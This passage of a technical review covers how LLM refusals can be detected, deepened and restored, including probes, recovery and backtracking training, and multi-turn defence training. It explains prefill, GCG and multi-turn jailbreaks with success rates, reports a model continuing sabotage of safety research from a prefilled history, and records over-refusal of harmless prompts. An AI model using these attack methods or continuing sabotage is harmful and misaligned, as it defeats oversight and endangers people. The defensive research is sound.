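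$$S(x) = \cos\big(\nabla_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}(x, \text{“Sure”}),\; g_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

Here 𝓛 measures how unlikely the reply is, *θ* is a set of parameters important to safety, and *g*<sub>unsafe</sub> is the average for harmful prompts. To apply this to conversations, the researchers scored groups of one or more consecutive user messages and kept the highest score.

The test used 537 jailbreak conversations written by people. On Llama 3.1 8B, groups of three messages separated these from 183 harmless, model-written conversations about subjects such as cooking and travel with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC fell to 0.76 when the comparison set was 2,000 real conversations matched to the attacks for length. A threshold that wrongly flagged 9% of the model-written conversations flagged 91% of the real ones.

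The attacks were the same in both tests, so spreading the intent over several turns can't explain that fall. It came from the harmless examples, because real users write about sensitive subjects, role-play and sometimes paste in jailbreak text. Scoring more messages together had a smaller effect, lowering the AUROC from 0.81 for single messages to 0.74 for the entire history. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to harmless messages diluting the signal.

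The detector generalised poorly in two further tests. On 149 successful Crescendo conversations, it did no better than guessing when given single messages. With groups of three, its AUROC fell to 0.31, meaning it usually rated the attacks as safer than real harmless conversations. On Qwen2.5-7B, no setting had an AUROC above 0.59, and using the entire history worked best, so dilution can't explain the weak results there.

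None of this shows that the models missed the harm. The detector read only the user's messages, but in Crescendo the harmful content often appears first in the model's replies. The detector's score also depends on how the model would move towards compliance, so a low score could mean that the model detected no harm or that it was already inclined to comply.

### Whether the model uses the signal

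Even a perfect probe can find information that plays no part in the decision to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson tested what refusal depends on by copying part of the activations from one request into another in a matched pair and measuring how far the model's refusal signal moved. In OLMo-3-7B, copying more of the information the model uses to judge right and wrong kept increasing the effect on its moral judgements, up to 66% of the effect of a full swap. The effect on refusal levelled off at about 24%, roughly what a single harm direction could achieve. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two effects were nearly equal.

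OLMo may therefore represent that something is wrong without this affecting whether it refuses. The result is tentative because it comes from 42 pairs, the model refused only about 17% of even the most severe requests, and one estimate of the gap between judgement and refusal is compatible with no gap. But the contrast with Llama means developers can't assume a finding about one model family applies to another.

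A signal that detects harm well may also fail to repair the model's behavior. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a monitor on Qwen2.5-1.5B caught every harmful prompt under one attack, with no false alarms. In the best settings, strengthening the same signal inside the model restored refusals to 71–83% of harmful prompts, but the model then also refused 40–50% of harmless ones. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found a similar gap for factual errors, which probes could detect but steering failed to correct in all seven models tested.

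Most of this work uses open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, because outsiders can't usually read the activations of commercial models. The main exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which provides the best evidence about an explicit harmful request in a very long input. Kramár and colleagues could still detect the harm from the model's activations among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. They studied only detection, so their results don't show whether Gemini refused.

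When the request follows many examples of compliance, the evidence is ambiguous. Chen and colleagues describe the drift they observed as a move away from the region of activations associated with refusal. The model may no longer detect the harm, or it may still detect it but become less likely to refuse. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the influence of false or harmful examples emerged only in the later layers. That finding is consistent with early layers detecting the harm and later layers overriding that signal, but it doesn't prove that this happens.

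Evidence from inside models conflicts on harmful purposes spread over several turns. The evidence from Chua and colleagues on harm that emerges after the reply has begun is indirect, because their requests were disguised but harmful from the start. None of these studies measures what happens inside a model when a tool result reveals the user's purpose. Anthropic's probes for planted instructions suggest that such instructions leave a readable trace inside the model, but an agent can detect that a file contains instructions without recognizing that a court order changes what the user is asking for.

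The four versions of the customer file proposed earlier could fill that gap. A researcher would record the activations after the agent reads the file and before its next call, then compare the version with a court order against the user to the version whose order names someone unrelated. If the probe's harm reading rises only for the order against the user and the agent looks up the address anyway, it probably noticed the harm and carried on. If the reading doesn't rise, the agent may have missed the harm, but that inference holds only if the same probe responds in runs where the agent reads the order and stops.

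## Training a model to stop partway through a reply

An agent that reads a court order and looks up the woman's address anyway may have detected the harm but not acted on it. One remedy is to train models to stop partway through a reply. Ordinary refusal training gives them almost no practice at this because its refusals come at the start of the reply.

Since 2024, researchers have found several ways to give models practice at stopping partway through a reply. These methods work well when an attacker forces the model to begin a harmful reply. It is less clear how much they help when a request looks harmless at first, because most tests use requests that are harmful from the start.

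### Why refusals sit at the start

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how much safety training changes a model at each point in a reply. They used Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which exist both as base models, trained only to predict text, and as aligned chat models. For each of 330 harmful instructions from HEx-PHI, a public test set, they had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 write a harmful answer. They then fed each answer to both versions of a model, token by token, and compared the probabilities the two versions gave to every possible next token. Their measure was the KL divergence:

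$$D_k = \sum_{v} P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\,\log\frac{P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here *x* is the instruction, *y*<sub><*k*</sub> is the part of the harmful answer before position *k*, and *v* runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero when the two versions agree and grows as they differ more.

Qi and colleagues compared an aligned model's token predictions with those of its base model on harmful answers. The predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would have. They call this shallow safety alignment.

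The difference is concentrated at the start of the reply because the first few words largely determine the rest. The aligned Llama model began 96% of its replies to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base models begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, without any safety training. Safety training can therefore get most of its benefit by making a few opening words more likely.

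The usual training does nothing to extend the change beyond the start of a reply. People who write example replies don't write half a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely starts a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

The probability of a harmful reply *h* is the product of two factors:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\;P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

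Suppose training cuts the probability of a harmful reply's first token, *h*<sub>1</sub>, to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.9. The whole reply then has a probability of 0.0009, so the model looks safe in an ordinary test. But if the reply starts with *h*<sub>1</sub> for any reason, the model will write the rest 90% of the time.

An attacker can get a reply past its opening with a prefill, which is text placed at the start of the reply for the model to continue. When Qi and colleagues prefilled five tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned Llama model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens the rate rose to 57.0%. A reply can also get past its opening without an attacker. If a delivery plan looks legitimate when the model starts writing, the model has no reason to refuse in the first few tokens.

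### Teaching recovery

To deepen the effect, Qi and colleagues trained on recovery examples. Each consists of a harmful instruction, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer and then a refusal. The join is abrupt, with the refusal sometimes starting in the middle of a sentence. In half the cases *k* was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. They combined 256 such examples with harmless instructions, for which the target was the original model's own reply, and minimised

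$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y' \mid x')\big]$$

where *r* is the refusal, *x′* and *y′* are a harmless instruction and its reply, and *α* was 0.2. The second term keeps the model from changing how it answers ordinary requests.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat. GCG is an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The last attack varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its tokens.

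| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |

Retraining made the model only slightly less useful. In a comparison with an older OpenAI model, judges preferred the retrained model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

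The prefills in this test were no longer than those in the training. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, gave much longer harmful prefills to models trained on recovery examples. The models refused less often as the prefill grew, and only about 40% of the time at 500 tokens. Fifty steps of ordinary instruction training on harmless data also cut the refusal rate of a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B from 90% to 10% with a 100-token prefill.

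### Protecting the first tokens

Later training can remove the opening refusal too. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama model on 100 harmful examples, six updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were in the first few tokens. They therefore designed a training objective that holds those tokens close to the original model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

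*P<sub>θ</sub>* is the model being fine-tuned, *σ* is the same 0-to-1 function as before, and *β<sub>t</sub>* sets how tightly the objective holds position *t*. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it multiplies each token's contribution to an update by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(-\beta_t\log\frac{P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

This weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the new training makes a token more likely. If a token becomes about 7.4 times as likely, the logarithm of that ratio is 2. With *β<sub>t</sub>* = 2, which the researchers used for the second to fifth tokens, the weight is then 0.04, and training on the token has almost no further effect on its probability. With *β<sub>t</sub>* = 0.1, which they used after the fifth token, the weight is still 0.90.

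After fine-tuning on the harmful examples with this objective, Llama's attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The objective also limited accidental damage to the model's safety. Ordinary fine-tuning to summarise conversations raised the attack success rate to 23.4%, but with the constraint it reached only 3.2%. The model learned most new tasks about as well as it did under ordinary fine-tuning, though it scored 37.4% rather than 41.7% on a set of school mathematics problems.

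This constraint is useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, but it preserves refusal in the first few tokens without extending it to later ones. Because it barely constrains anything after the fifth token, it probably wouldn't protect a model's learned ability to recover later in a reply.

### Discarding the reply and starting again

A refusal in the middle of a reply leaves the harmful opening in place. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to discard that opening. The model writes a special reset token and then a new reply, and software deletes the part of the reply before the token. The first attempt stays in the context window while the model writes the second, which may help make the second one safer.

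The training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to follow the opening of a harmful answer with the reset token and a safe reply. A classifier picked openings that were already recognisably unsafe, and the model was not trained to write the openings themselves. The second stage was preference training on two kinds of pair. In one, the preferred response was a harmful opening followed by a reset and a safe reply, and the rejected response was the complete harmful answer. The other kind was meant to discourage needless resets. Its preferred response was a plain safe reply, and its rejected response began safely, reset and then turned harmful.

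The models learned to reset mainly in the second stage of training. Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2% of the 1,033 safety prompts after the first stage and on 49.9% after the second. It then gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of the prompts, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without resets (the abstract gives 6.1% instead of 5.2%). For Gemma-2-2B, the rates were 6.1% with resets and 10.8% without.

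The gains were larger under attack. Prefills succeeded against Llama 85.0% of the time without backtracking and 2.6% with it. An attack the researchers designed to suppress the reset token succeeded 21.0% of the time, down from 73.0%. Long role-play prompts generated by the AutoDAN method still succeeded 37.0% of the time, perhaps because they were unlike anything in the training data. Sampling ten answers per prompt still produced at least one unsafe answer for 16% of the prompts, compared with 66% without backtracking.

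Backtracking had little effect on usefulness. On MT-Bench, which scores answers to questions on subjects such as writing and mathematics, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 and Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96. The models almost never reset on ordinary questions, but they sometimes discarded a safe opening when replying to a safety prompt. MT-Bench doesn't test harmless requests that sound harmful, so these scores provide little evidence about over-refusal. On the safety prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first word of the final reply. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of that delay with little loss of safety.

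Starting again is a poor fit for long replies because, as *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out, a model may have written pages of acceptable text before a single toxic sentence. The paper's method, BSAFE, replaces only the offending passage. But models trained on BSAFE data gave worse answers. In a later comparison by some of the same researchers, a judge preferred the BSAFE-trained model to an ordinary one only 28.2% of the time.

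That comparison appears in Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, which describes a simpler command that deletes a stated number of tokens. To create training examples, the researchers started with a good answer from the model and inserted a harmful passage that fitted the surrounding text. They knew exactly what the model should delete and how the answer should continue, and with this data the judge preferred the new model 49.4% of the time. They followed this with reinforcement learning on the model's own replies, using another model as a critic:

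| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote nothing harmful | 1 |
| Deleted harmful text and continued well | 1 |
| Deleted harmful text but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Deleted harmless text | −0.5 |
| Left harmful text in place | −1 |

The model receives as much reward for a successful correction as for a reply with no harmful text, so the reward does little to discourage it from writing harmful text in the first place. This matters when output streams to a user, because the software must hold back enough text to delete a harmful passage before anyone reads it.

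One test, a "middle filling" attack, closely resembles harm that emerges during a reply, because the harmful material follows a harmless beginning. The attack succeeded 81% of the time against the original Llama 3 8B, 5% after supervised training, and 3% after reinforcement learning was added. Reinforcement learning helped much more with ordinary harmful queries, lowering the rate from 16% to 1%. When all deletions were blocked on such queries, the rate rose from 1% to 18%. Blocking only deletions in the middle of a reply raised it to 7%, so part of the benefit comes from the model's ability to correct a reply late.

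The trained models scored within 0.3 points of the originals on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, but none of these tests measures over-refusal. The penalty for deleting harmless text should discourage some false alarms. Training took about 800 hours of processor time per model, which is modest for a large developer.

### Bringing the model's judgment back

Any-Depth Alignment, a method from Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Chat software places a short marker before each reply to show that the assistant's turn has begun, and the method inserts this marker again while the model is writing. In training, refusals come straight after the marker, so the researchers reasoned that repeating it might prompt the model to judge the request again.

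One version, called rethinking, makes a temporary copy of the reply at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens. It inserts the marker in the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software returns the refusal and stops the reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original reply. The other version inserts the marker but generates no text after it, and instead uses a linear probe on the model's activations at the marker to determine whether to stop.

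The probe results support the idea that the marker matters. Across several model families, probes at the inserted marker classified conversations as harmful or harmless with over 99.5% accuracy, well above probes at the model's last token. Activations at the marker also separated harmful from harmless conversations more cleanly as the reply grew longer. That could be partly because a longer harmful reply contains more harmful words, so it doesn't show that the model had judged the request correctly at the start.

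To test deep prefills, the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers, which averaged over 3,500 tokens, and used the openings of those answers as prefills. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B in percent. The middle columns show how often each method refused or blocked a reply after a 500-token harmful opening, and the last column shows how often it raised a false alarm on harmless XSTest prompts.

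| Method | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 |
| Recovery training | 58.1 | 47.0 | 12.8 |
| Asking the model whether its reply is harmful | 99.2 | 95.0 | 20.6 |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier | 94.6 | 93.0 | 1.3 |
| Marker with rethinking | 90.8 | 79.2 | 6.2 |
| Marker with probe | 100.0 | 99.7 | 0.4 |

For the first two methods, the false alarms are the model's own refusals of harmless prompts, while for the others they are harmless prompts that a check flagged. Adding a probe can't remove the model's existing refusals, so users of this Gemma model would still encounter the original 14%. The paper also reports that recovery training often causes double-digit rates of over-refusal, but the Gemma figures show no increase. The problem seems to occur mainly in Llama-2, where the researchers say the training improved robustness but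 also increased refusals.

The probe stayed close to 100% with openings of up to 2,500 tokens. Rethinking depends more on the model's safety training than the probe does. Rethinking did worse on a DeepSeek model where the probe worked well, so that model apparently represented the harm without refusing. On Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, a 100-token opening cut refusals to below 25%, and rethinking restored them to over 95% even with a 500-token opening.

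Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the text is, because the model reuses computation it has already done. A separate classifier took nearly half a second for a 10,000-token reply. The probe needs access to the model's activations, which outside developers usually lack. Anyone who runs an open model can also switch the probe off.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that a few harmful tokens may appear before a check stops the reply. If the check runs only every 100 tokens, more than a few could appear. At about 3.5 characters per token, 100 tokens is about 350 characters, enough to give a woman's address and the hours when she is at home.

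### Changing the order of the training

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, made refusals deeper without any examples of stopping partway. They used ordinary preference pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe reply to the same prompt, but presented the easier pairs first. To rate a pair, they had the untrained model answer the prompt and measured whether its answer was closer in meaning to the safe reply or the unsafe one:

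$$m = \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^-})$$

The terms *e* are numerical representations of the model's answer *ŷ*, the safe reply *y*<sup>+</sup> and the unsafe reply *y*<sup>−</sup>. A high *m* means the model already leans towards safety, so the pair is easy. Training ran in three stages of increasing difficulty, and each stage gradually introduced harder pairs. The model from one stage served as the reference for the next.

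To see how deep the effect went, the researchers measured per-token suppression, which is the log-probability of an unsafe token under the unaligned model minus its log-probability under the aligned one:

$$\delta(t) = \log P_{\text{unaligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Averaged across three models, the mean log reduction in the token's probability over positions 20 to 100 of unsafe replies was 3.3 with standard preference training and 9.0 with the curriculum. If the logarithms are natural, a reduction of 3.3 makes the token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 about 8,000 times. Standard training therefore had some effect well past the opening, and the curriculum had a much stronger one.

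Suppressing one unsafe word doesn't guarantee a refusal, since the model can choose another. When the researchers prefilled 20 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack succeeded 45% of the time on average after standard training and 23% after the curriculum. The judge scored the prefilled text together with the continuation, so it may have counted some replies as harmful even though the model broke off. Even so, attack success fell far less than one might expect from the suppression figures.

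The curriculum lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.9 to 3.0 points compared with standard training. Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, was at most 1.1% on average on XSTest. The three models had 8 or 9 billion parameters each, and their original safety training had been removed beforehand. The normal releases already refused nearly all the harmful requests in the test sets, so the curriculum had little room to improve them.

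### Prefill tests on recent Claude models

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that newer models can do worse on prefills than older ones. Anthropic ran about 2,900 automated investigations per model, in which a simulated attacker could insert complete harmful turns into the conversation as though Claude had written them. Mythos 5, which has the same parameters as Fable 5, was somewhat more vulnerable than other recent Claude models. It behaved about as badly as the older Sonnet 4.6 and worse than Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview.

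A partial prefill, where the model must finish an incomplete reply, is a stronger attack. Anthropic has generally withheld this feature from outside users since Opus 4.6. That blocks an easy attack but doesn't change what the model does when a reply goes wrong for another reason.

In a related test on agents, the UK's AI Security Institute gave models a history in which they appeared to have already begun sabotaging AI safety research, then let them continue. A pre-release version of Mythos 5 actively carried on the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The pre-release Mythos 5 never started such sabotage on its own in the institute's tests. Anthropic doesn't consider the weakness entirely new or actively dangerous. It has since released newer models, including Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which may behave differently.

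The institute explained why a real agent might be in this position without an attacker. In one of its examples, the agent is unsure at first what the user wants and finds out later, as happens when the delivery agent learns whom it is looking for. If the agent tends to continue whatever is already in the history, it would then be less likely to stop.

### From bad openings to late-revealed harm

Most of these methods train a model to stop after it has begun a harmful reply, which does not necessarily teach it to notice harmful intent that appears late in the input. In the training examples, the request is harmful from the start and the model should have refused immediately. A model can learn from these examples to return to a refusal it would have given anyway. The delivery agent was right to start, so it has no earlier refusal to return to. It has to notice that a new fact has changed the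 meaning of the task.

Sel and colleagues' examples are a closer match, because the reply begins harmlessly and becomes harmful later. But their inserted passages are harmful in themselves. In the delivery plan, the harmful line is an address that looks like every other address, and only the rest of the conversation shows what is wrong with it. A model probably needs training on whole conversations to learn to make that connection.

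Chat software already inserts a marker before every reply, so a model under a Crescendo attack gets a new one at each turn, yet the attack often succeeds. In many systems, an agent also gets one after each tool result. The marker can restore a judgment the model is able to make, but it can't help if the model has missed the harm. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues suggest, as future work, inserting markers just before an agent acts. This could help an agent that has noticed the court order but is about to look up the address anyway.

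A more direct test would let a model write half of a legitimate route plan, then deliver the message that reveals the harmful intent before the model continues. This can happen with streamed input, or when a tool result arrives while the model is still working. A control version would deliver an ordinary message at the same point. The model should withhold the address in the first version and write it in the control. The half-written plans should come from several models, because Anthropic has found that a model is more likely to repeat destructive behaviour when it continues a transcript of its own earlier misconduct.

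## Training a model to reassess intent as a conversation goes on

A model that can stop partway through a harmful reply may still fail to detect a change in the user's intent, such as when a user who has spent forty messages planning deliveries starts trying to locate a particular woman. The model therefore also needs training in reassessing intent as messages arrive. Designers of this training must choose the examples, which turns to reward, whether the model must put its assessment into words, and what it should do after making that assessment.

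Methods published in 2026 make small models much harder to mislead over several turns, but over-refusal usually rose too where researchers measured it. Nearly all the evidence comes from chat rather than from agents that encounter the harm in a tool result.

### What to train on

The obvious approach is to train on conversations in which someone attacks the model. In 2024, RedQueen used such conversations to train models to prefer safe replies to unsafe ones. The team that developed the ActorAttack jailbreak built SafeMT, which trains a model to refuse at the first turn where it would otherwise produce harmful content. MUSE-D (2025) also trains on risky turns earlier in the conversation, often by rewriting the model's replies there as refusals.

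This kind of training may teach a model to recognise one attack and little else. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on Qwen2.5-7B. SafeMT cut ActorAttack's success rate from 47.2% to 3.1%, but a newer attack still succeeded 28.3% of the time. On one test of single-message jailbreaks, the success rate rose from 36.4% to 41.8%.

For more variety, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) included five kinds of multi-turn attack in the training set for *SHALLOWDEFEND*, all based on requests from AdvBench. Half of the conversations in the set are harmless ones from UltraChat, a public collection of chats. The researchers matched these to the attacks in form and number of turns so that a model couldn't tell the two apart by length.

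*TRACE* instead trains on single requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. (He and colleagues gave their own, different method the same name.) The reasoning is that many different conversations lead to much the same harmful answer. A model that has become unlikely to write that answer after a direct request should then also be unlikely to write it after ten turns of preparation. The paper derives a limit on *R*, the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation:

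$$R \le \left[1-\rho\left(1-e^{\,2\varepsilon-\Delta}\right)\right]B + L$$

*B* is the original model's probability of writing something unsafe, summed over every point in the same conversations, and *ρ* is the share of that risk that has a counterpart in the training examples. *Δ* measures how strongly training suppressed unsafe text in those examples, *ε* how much that suppression can weaken in a conversation, and *L* any risk that training adds elsewhere. Suppose *ρ* is 0.8, *Δ* is 3 and *L* is 0. If *ε* is 0.5, the limit is 31% of *B*. If *ε* is 1.5, the limit equals *B*, so improvement is not guaranteed. The formula sets out the conditions for the approach to work, but only tests on real conversations can show whether they are met.

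In those tests, seven multi-turn attacks succeeded 29.0% of the time on average against five open models trained this way, compared with 51.9% when each model was trained with the best alternative method. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average fell from 59.9% before training to 27.1% after. X-Teaming, which adapts its messages to the model's replies, still succeeded 54.0% of the time across the five models. Some of the baselines look unreliable because the results for the untrained Qwen-3.5-27B match those for Llama-3.1-8B to two decimal places on all seven attacks, which is probably a copying error.

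Training also made Llama refuse 17.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 5.5%. A gentler setting lowered this to 12.2% but raised the average attack success rate to 31.3%, which looks like a good tradeoff.

### Which turn earns the reward

In a typical attack conversation, the early turns are easy to handle. Suppose a model handles six harmless questions correctly 99% of the time but the harmful seventh only half the time. Its average score is 0.92, and learning to refuse the seventh every time would raise it only to 0.99. A reward averaged over turns therefore provides little incentive to improve on the turn that matters most, so Ma and colleagues reward only the last turn, where the harmful request arrives.

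At every turn, their model first writes a line that assesses the user's intent and whether helping could cause real harm. It then writes a decision, either COMPLY or REFUSE, and after that its reply. The user's messages in each training conversation are fixed, but the model writes all its own replies. Because the researchers know whether they built the conversation from a harmful or a harmless request, a simple rule can set the reward:

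$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the last decision is correct and a reply follows it} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

No other model judges the reply, so a judge's mistakes can't affect the training. The rule requires a reply because a model could otherwise score full marks by writing REFUSE and stopping. The researchers also had to cap the length of each reply, because with a limit only on the whole conversation, the model learned to pad its answers to the easy early questions until it had no room to answer the hard one.

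The model goes through each conversation 16 times. Training strengthens the attempts that beat the group's average and weakens the rest, in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

If 12 of the 16 attempts end in the right decision, each of those 12 gets 0.58 and each of the other four gets −1.73. If all 16 reach the same decision, there is no difference to learn from.

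When Ma and colleagues spread the final result over all the turns instead, the model became less safe, but over-refusal fell to its lowest level.

He and colleagues nevertheless make a case for crediting particular earlier turns. They took conversations in which an attack had succeeded, deleted one earlier exchange at a time, and had the model answer the last message again. In 47% of cases the new answer was safe, which suggests that the deleted exchange had helped the attack. In the rest, the attack still worked. Some answers may have changed by chance, since the model wrote each one afresh. But the result fits Ma and colleagues' finding. Spreading credit over every turn rewards many that made no difference, so He and colleagues use only turns with a measured effect.

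*TRACE* applies similar reasoning to the words of a single reply. For each token *j* of a refusal, it compares the probability under the original model with the probability under a copy whose refusal direction researchers have removed. The logarithm of the ratio, *r<sub>j</sub>*, might be large for "cannot" and small for the "I" before it. Yet "I" helps to set up the refusal, so the method passes some credit back to it:

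$$G_j = r_j + \lambda\, G_{j+1}$$

If the values of *r<sub>j</sub>* for "I cannot help" are 0.2, 3 and 0.1, setting *λ* = 0.5 raises the credit for "I" from 0.2 to about 1.7. On Llama-3.1-8B, attacks succeeded 43.6% of the time when the method passed no credit back, 27.1% with *λ* = 0.5 and 40.3% with *λ* = 0.9.

### Making the model commit to a decision

Ma and colleagues tested ShallowDefend on fourteen benchmarks: five for safety in conversations, six for general ability and three for helpfulness. Besides the rule-based version, they trained one that is rewarded by a judge model. That version can also choose SAFE-REDIRECT, offering a safe alternative. The table shows the percentage of safe replies, both averaged over the five safety tests and for MHJ, a set of attacks written by people. It also shows the percentage of harmless prompts refused in XSTest and in XSB, a similar test set, and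 a score out of 10 for the quality of ordinary conversation.

| Model | Safe, all five tests | Safe, MHJ | Refused, XSTest | Refused, XSB | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9 | 38.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 6.2 |
| With written instructions only | 66.3 | 44.3 | 8.0 | 33.8 | 5.6 |
| Trained with the rule | 90.4 | 58.5 | 20.4 | 54.4 | 5.9 |
| Trained with the judge | 92.9 | 71.1 | 21.6 | 50.0 | 5.2 |
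| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1 | 22.3 | 7.2 | 15.6 | 6.1 |
| With written instructions only | 71.8 | 46.9 | 14.8 | 37.9 | 7.3 |
| Trained with the rule | 93.4 | 75.2 | 26.4 | 56.8 | 7.4 |
| Trained with the judge | 87.6 | 63.1 | 16.8 | 42.6 | 7.0 |

The best competing method, trained on the same conversations, reached 86.3% on the five safety tests for Llama and 85.7% for Qwen. Instructions to assess and decide helped even without training, especially for Qwen, but training made a much larger difference for Llama.

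Both models trained with the rule refused more than half of the harmless prompts in XSB, so Ma and colleagues seem too generous in calling the loss of helpfulness modest. Adding more harmless conversations to the training barely helped, probably because UltraChat consists of ordinary chats. A model can learn to distinguish attacks from requests for recipes without learning to distinguish them from innocent questions about dangerous subjects. Similarly, the detector that Sheta and colleagues tested worked well until they compared the attacks with real conversations.

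Average scores on general ability tests changed by half a point or less. But in those tests the model completes plain text outside the chat format and never writes an assessment or a decision, so the scores can't show whether these extra steps affect its work in a chat.

Ma and colleagues removed each step in turn to test its effect. Removing the decision line made the model less safe on every test, and worse than the original model on MHJ. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less but made the model refuse more harmless requests. The model therefore needs the assessment to decide accurately when to refuse, but the assessment does little to make it safer without the decision line.

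They also overwrote the model's decision on 104 harmful requests. Forcing REFUSE made even the untrained models reply safely every time. Forcing COMPLY made the untrained models much less safe, but the trained ones remained much safer, so training had changed the replies as well as the decision. The protection weakens when an attacker can write the start of the reply after the decision, particularly for Qwen, so this training doesn't replace training a model to recover mid-reply.

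*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why the decision to comply or refuse matters so much. In the study's tests, seven models that write out long reasoning could identify harmful requests almost perfectly but often fulfilled them anyway. Telling the models to consider the user's intent first didn't solve the problem. One small model concluded that writing a sexist email about a colleague would be unethical, then wrote one because the user had asked.

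The researchers blamed the order of the models' reasoning. These models had learned from mathematics and programming problems to restate a task and then solve it. The new training has the model state, between these steps, whether the request is harmful and why, in one sentence. If the request is harmful, the model concludes that no further thought is needed; otherwise, it goes on to solve the problem. About 1,000 single requests, some 900 of them harmful, were enough to teach this.

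The training cut the average rate of harmful responses to single requests from 83.5% to 4.8% in an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. But the model also refused more of the harmless prompts in XSTest, 14.0% compared with 0.4% before, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, refused 69.6% of them. The results depended heavily on the balance of harmful and harmless training examples. With no harmless examples, the 8-billion model refused 84.8% of the harmless prompts. With 500 harmless examples, it still gave harmful responses 73.8% of the time, so the training had achieved very little. Enlarging the whole training set to 3,000 examples reduced refusals of harmless prompts to 2.4% without making the model less safe.

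The effect also carried over to Crescendo conversations, although the training data included none. Averaged over tasks and models, harmful responses fell from 52.5% to 15%, compared with 22.5% for the best alternative. All the reported rates are multiples of 2.5%, so the test may have used as few as 40 conversations. With so few, the lead over the best alternative could be due to chance, but the fall from 52.5% is unlikely to be.

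The trained model often refused before the final request. In one test, the attacker wanted an article in the voice of someone who self-harms and denies the damage. The model refused when the attacker asked how such a person might justify the self-harm to themselves. In and colleagues count this as recognising the danger early. But a worried parent could ask the same question, and the model would probably refuse them too. Recording only whether the attack failed doesn't show whether the model judged the intent well or was suspicious of the whole subject.

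A firm decision also hides how unsure the model is. *Robust Critics* (2026) describes a method that keeps several possibilities open. At each turn, a model proposes *K* guesses about what the user wants, and a second model, the critic, gives each guess *i* a score *Q<sub>i</sub>*. The system then picks a guess at random, with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{Q_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{Q_k}}$$

Suppose the guesses are "planning deliveries", with a score of 2, and "looking for one person", with a score of 0. The system would act on the innocent guess 88% of the time. If a new message reverses the scores, it would act on the other guess just as often. A critic of this kind usually estimates the reward that will follow, so a high score means that a guess is useful to act on, but not necessarily that it is likely to be true.

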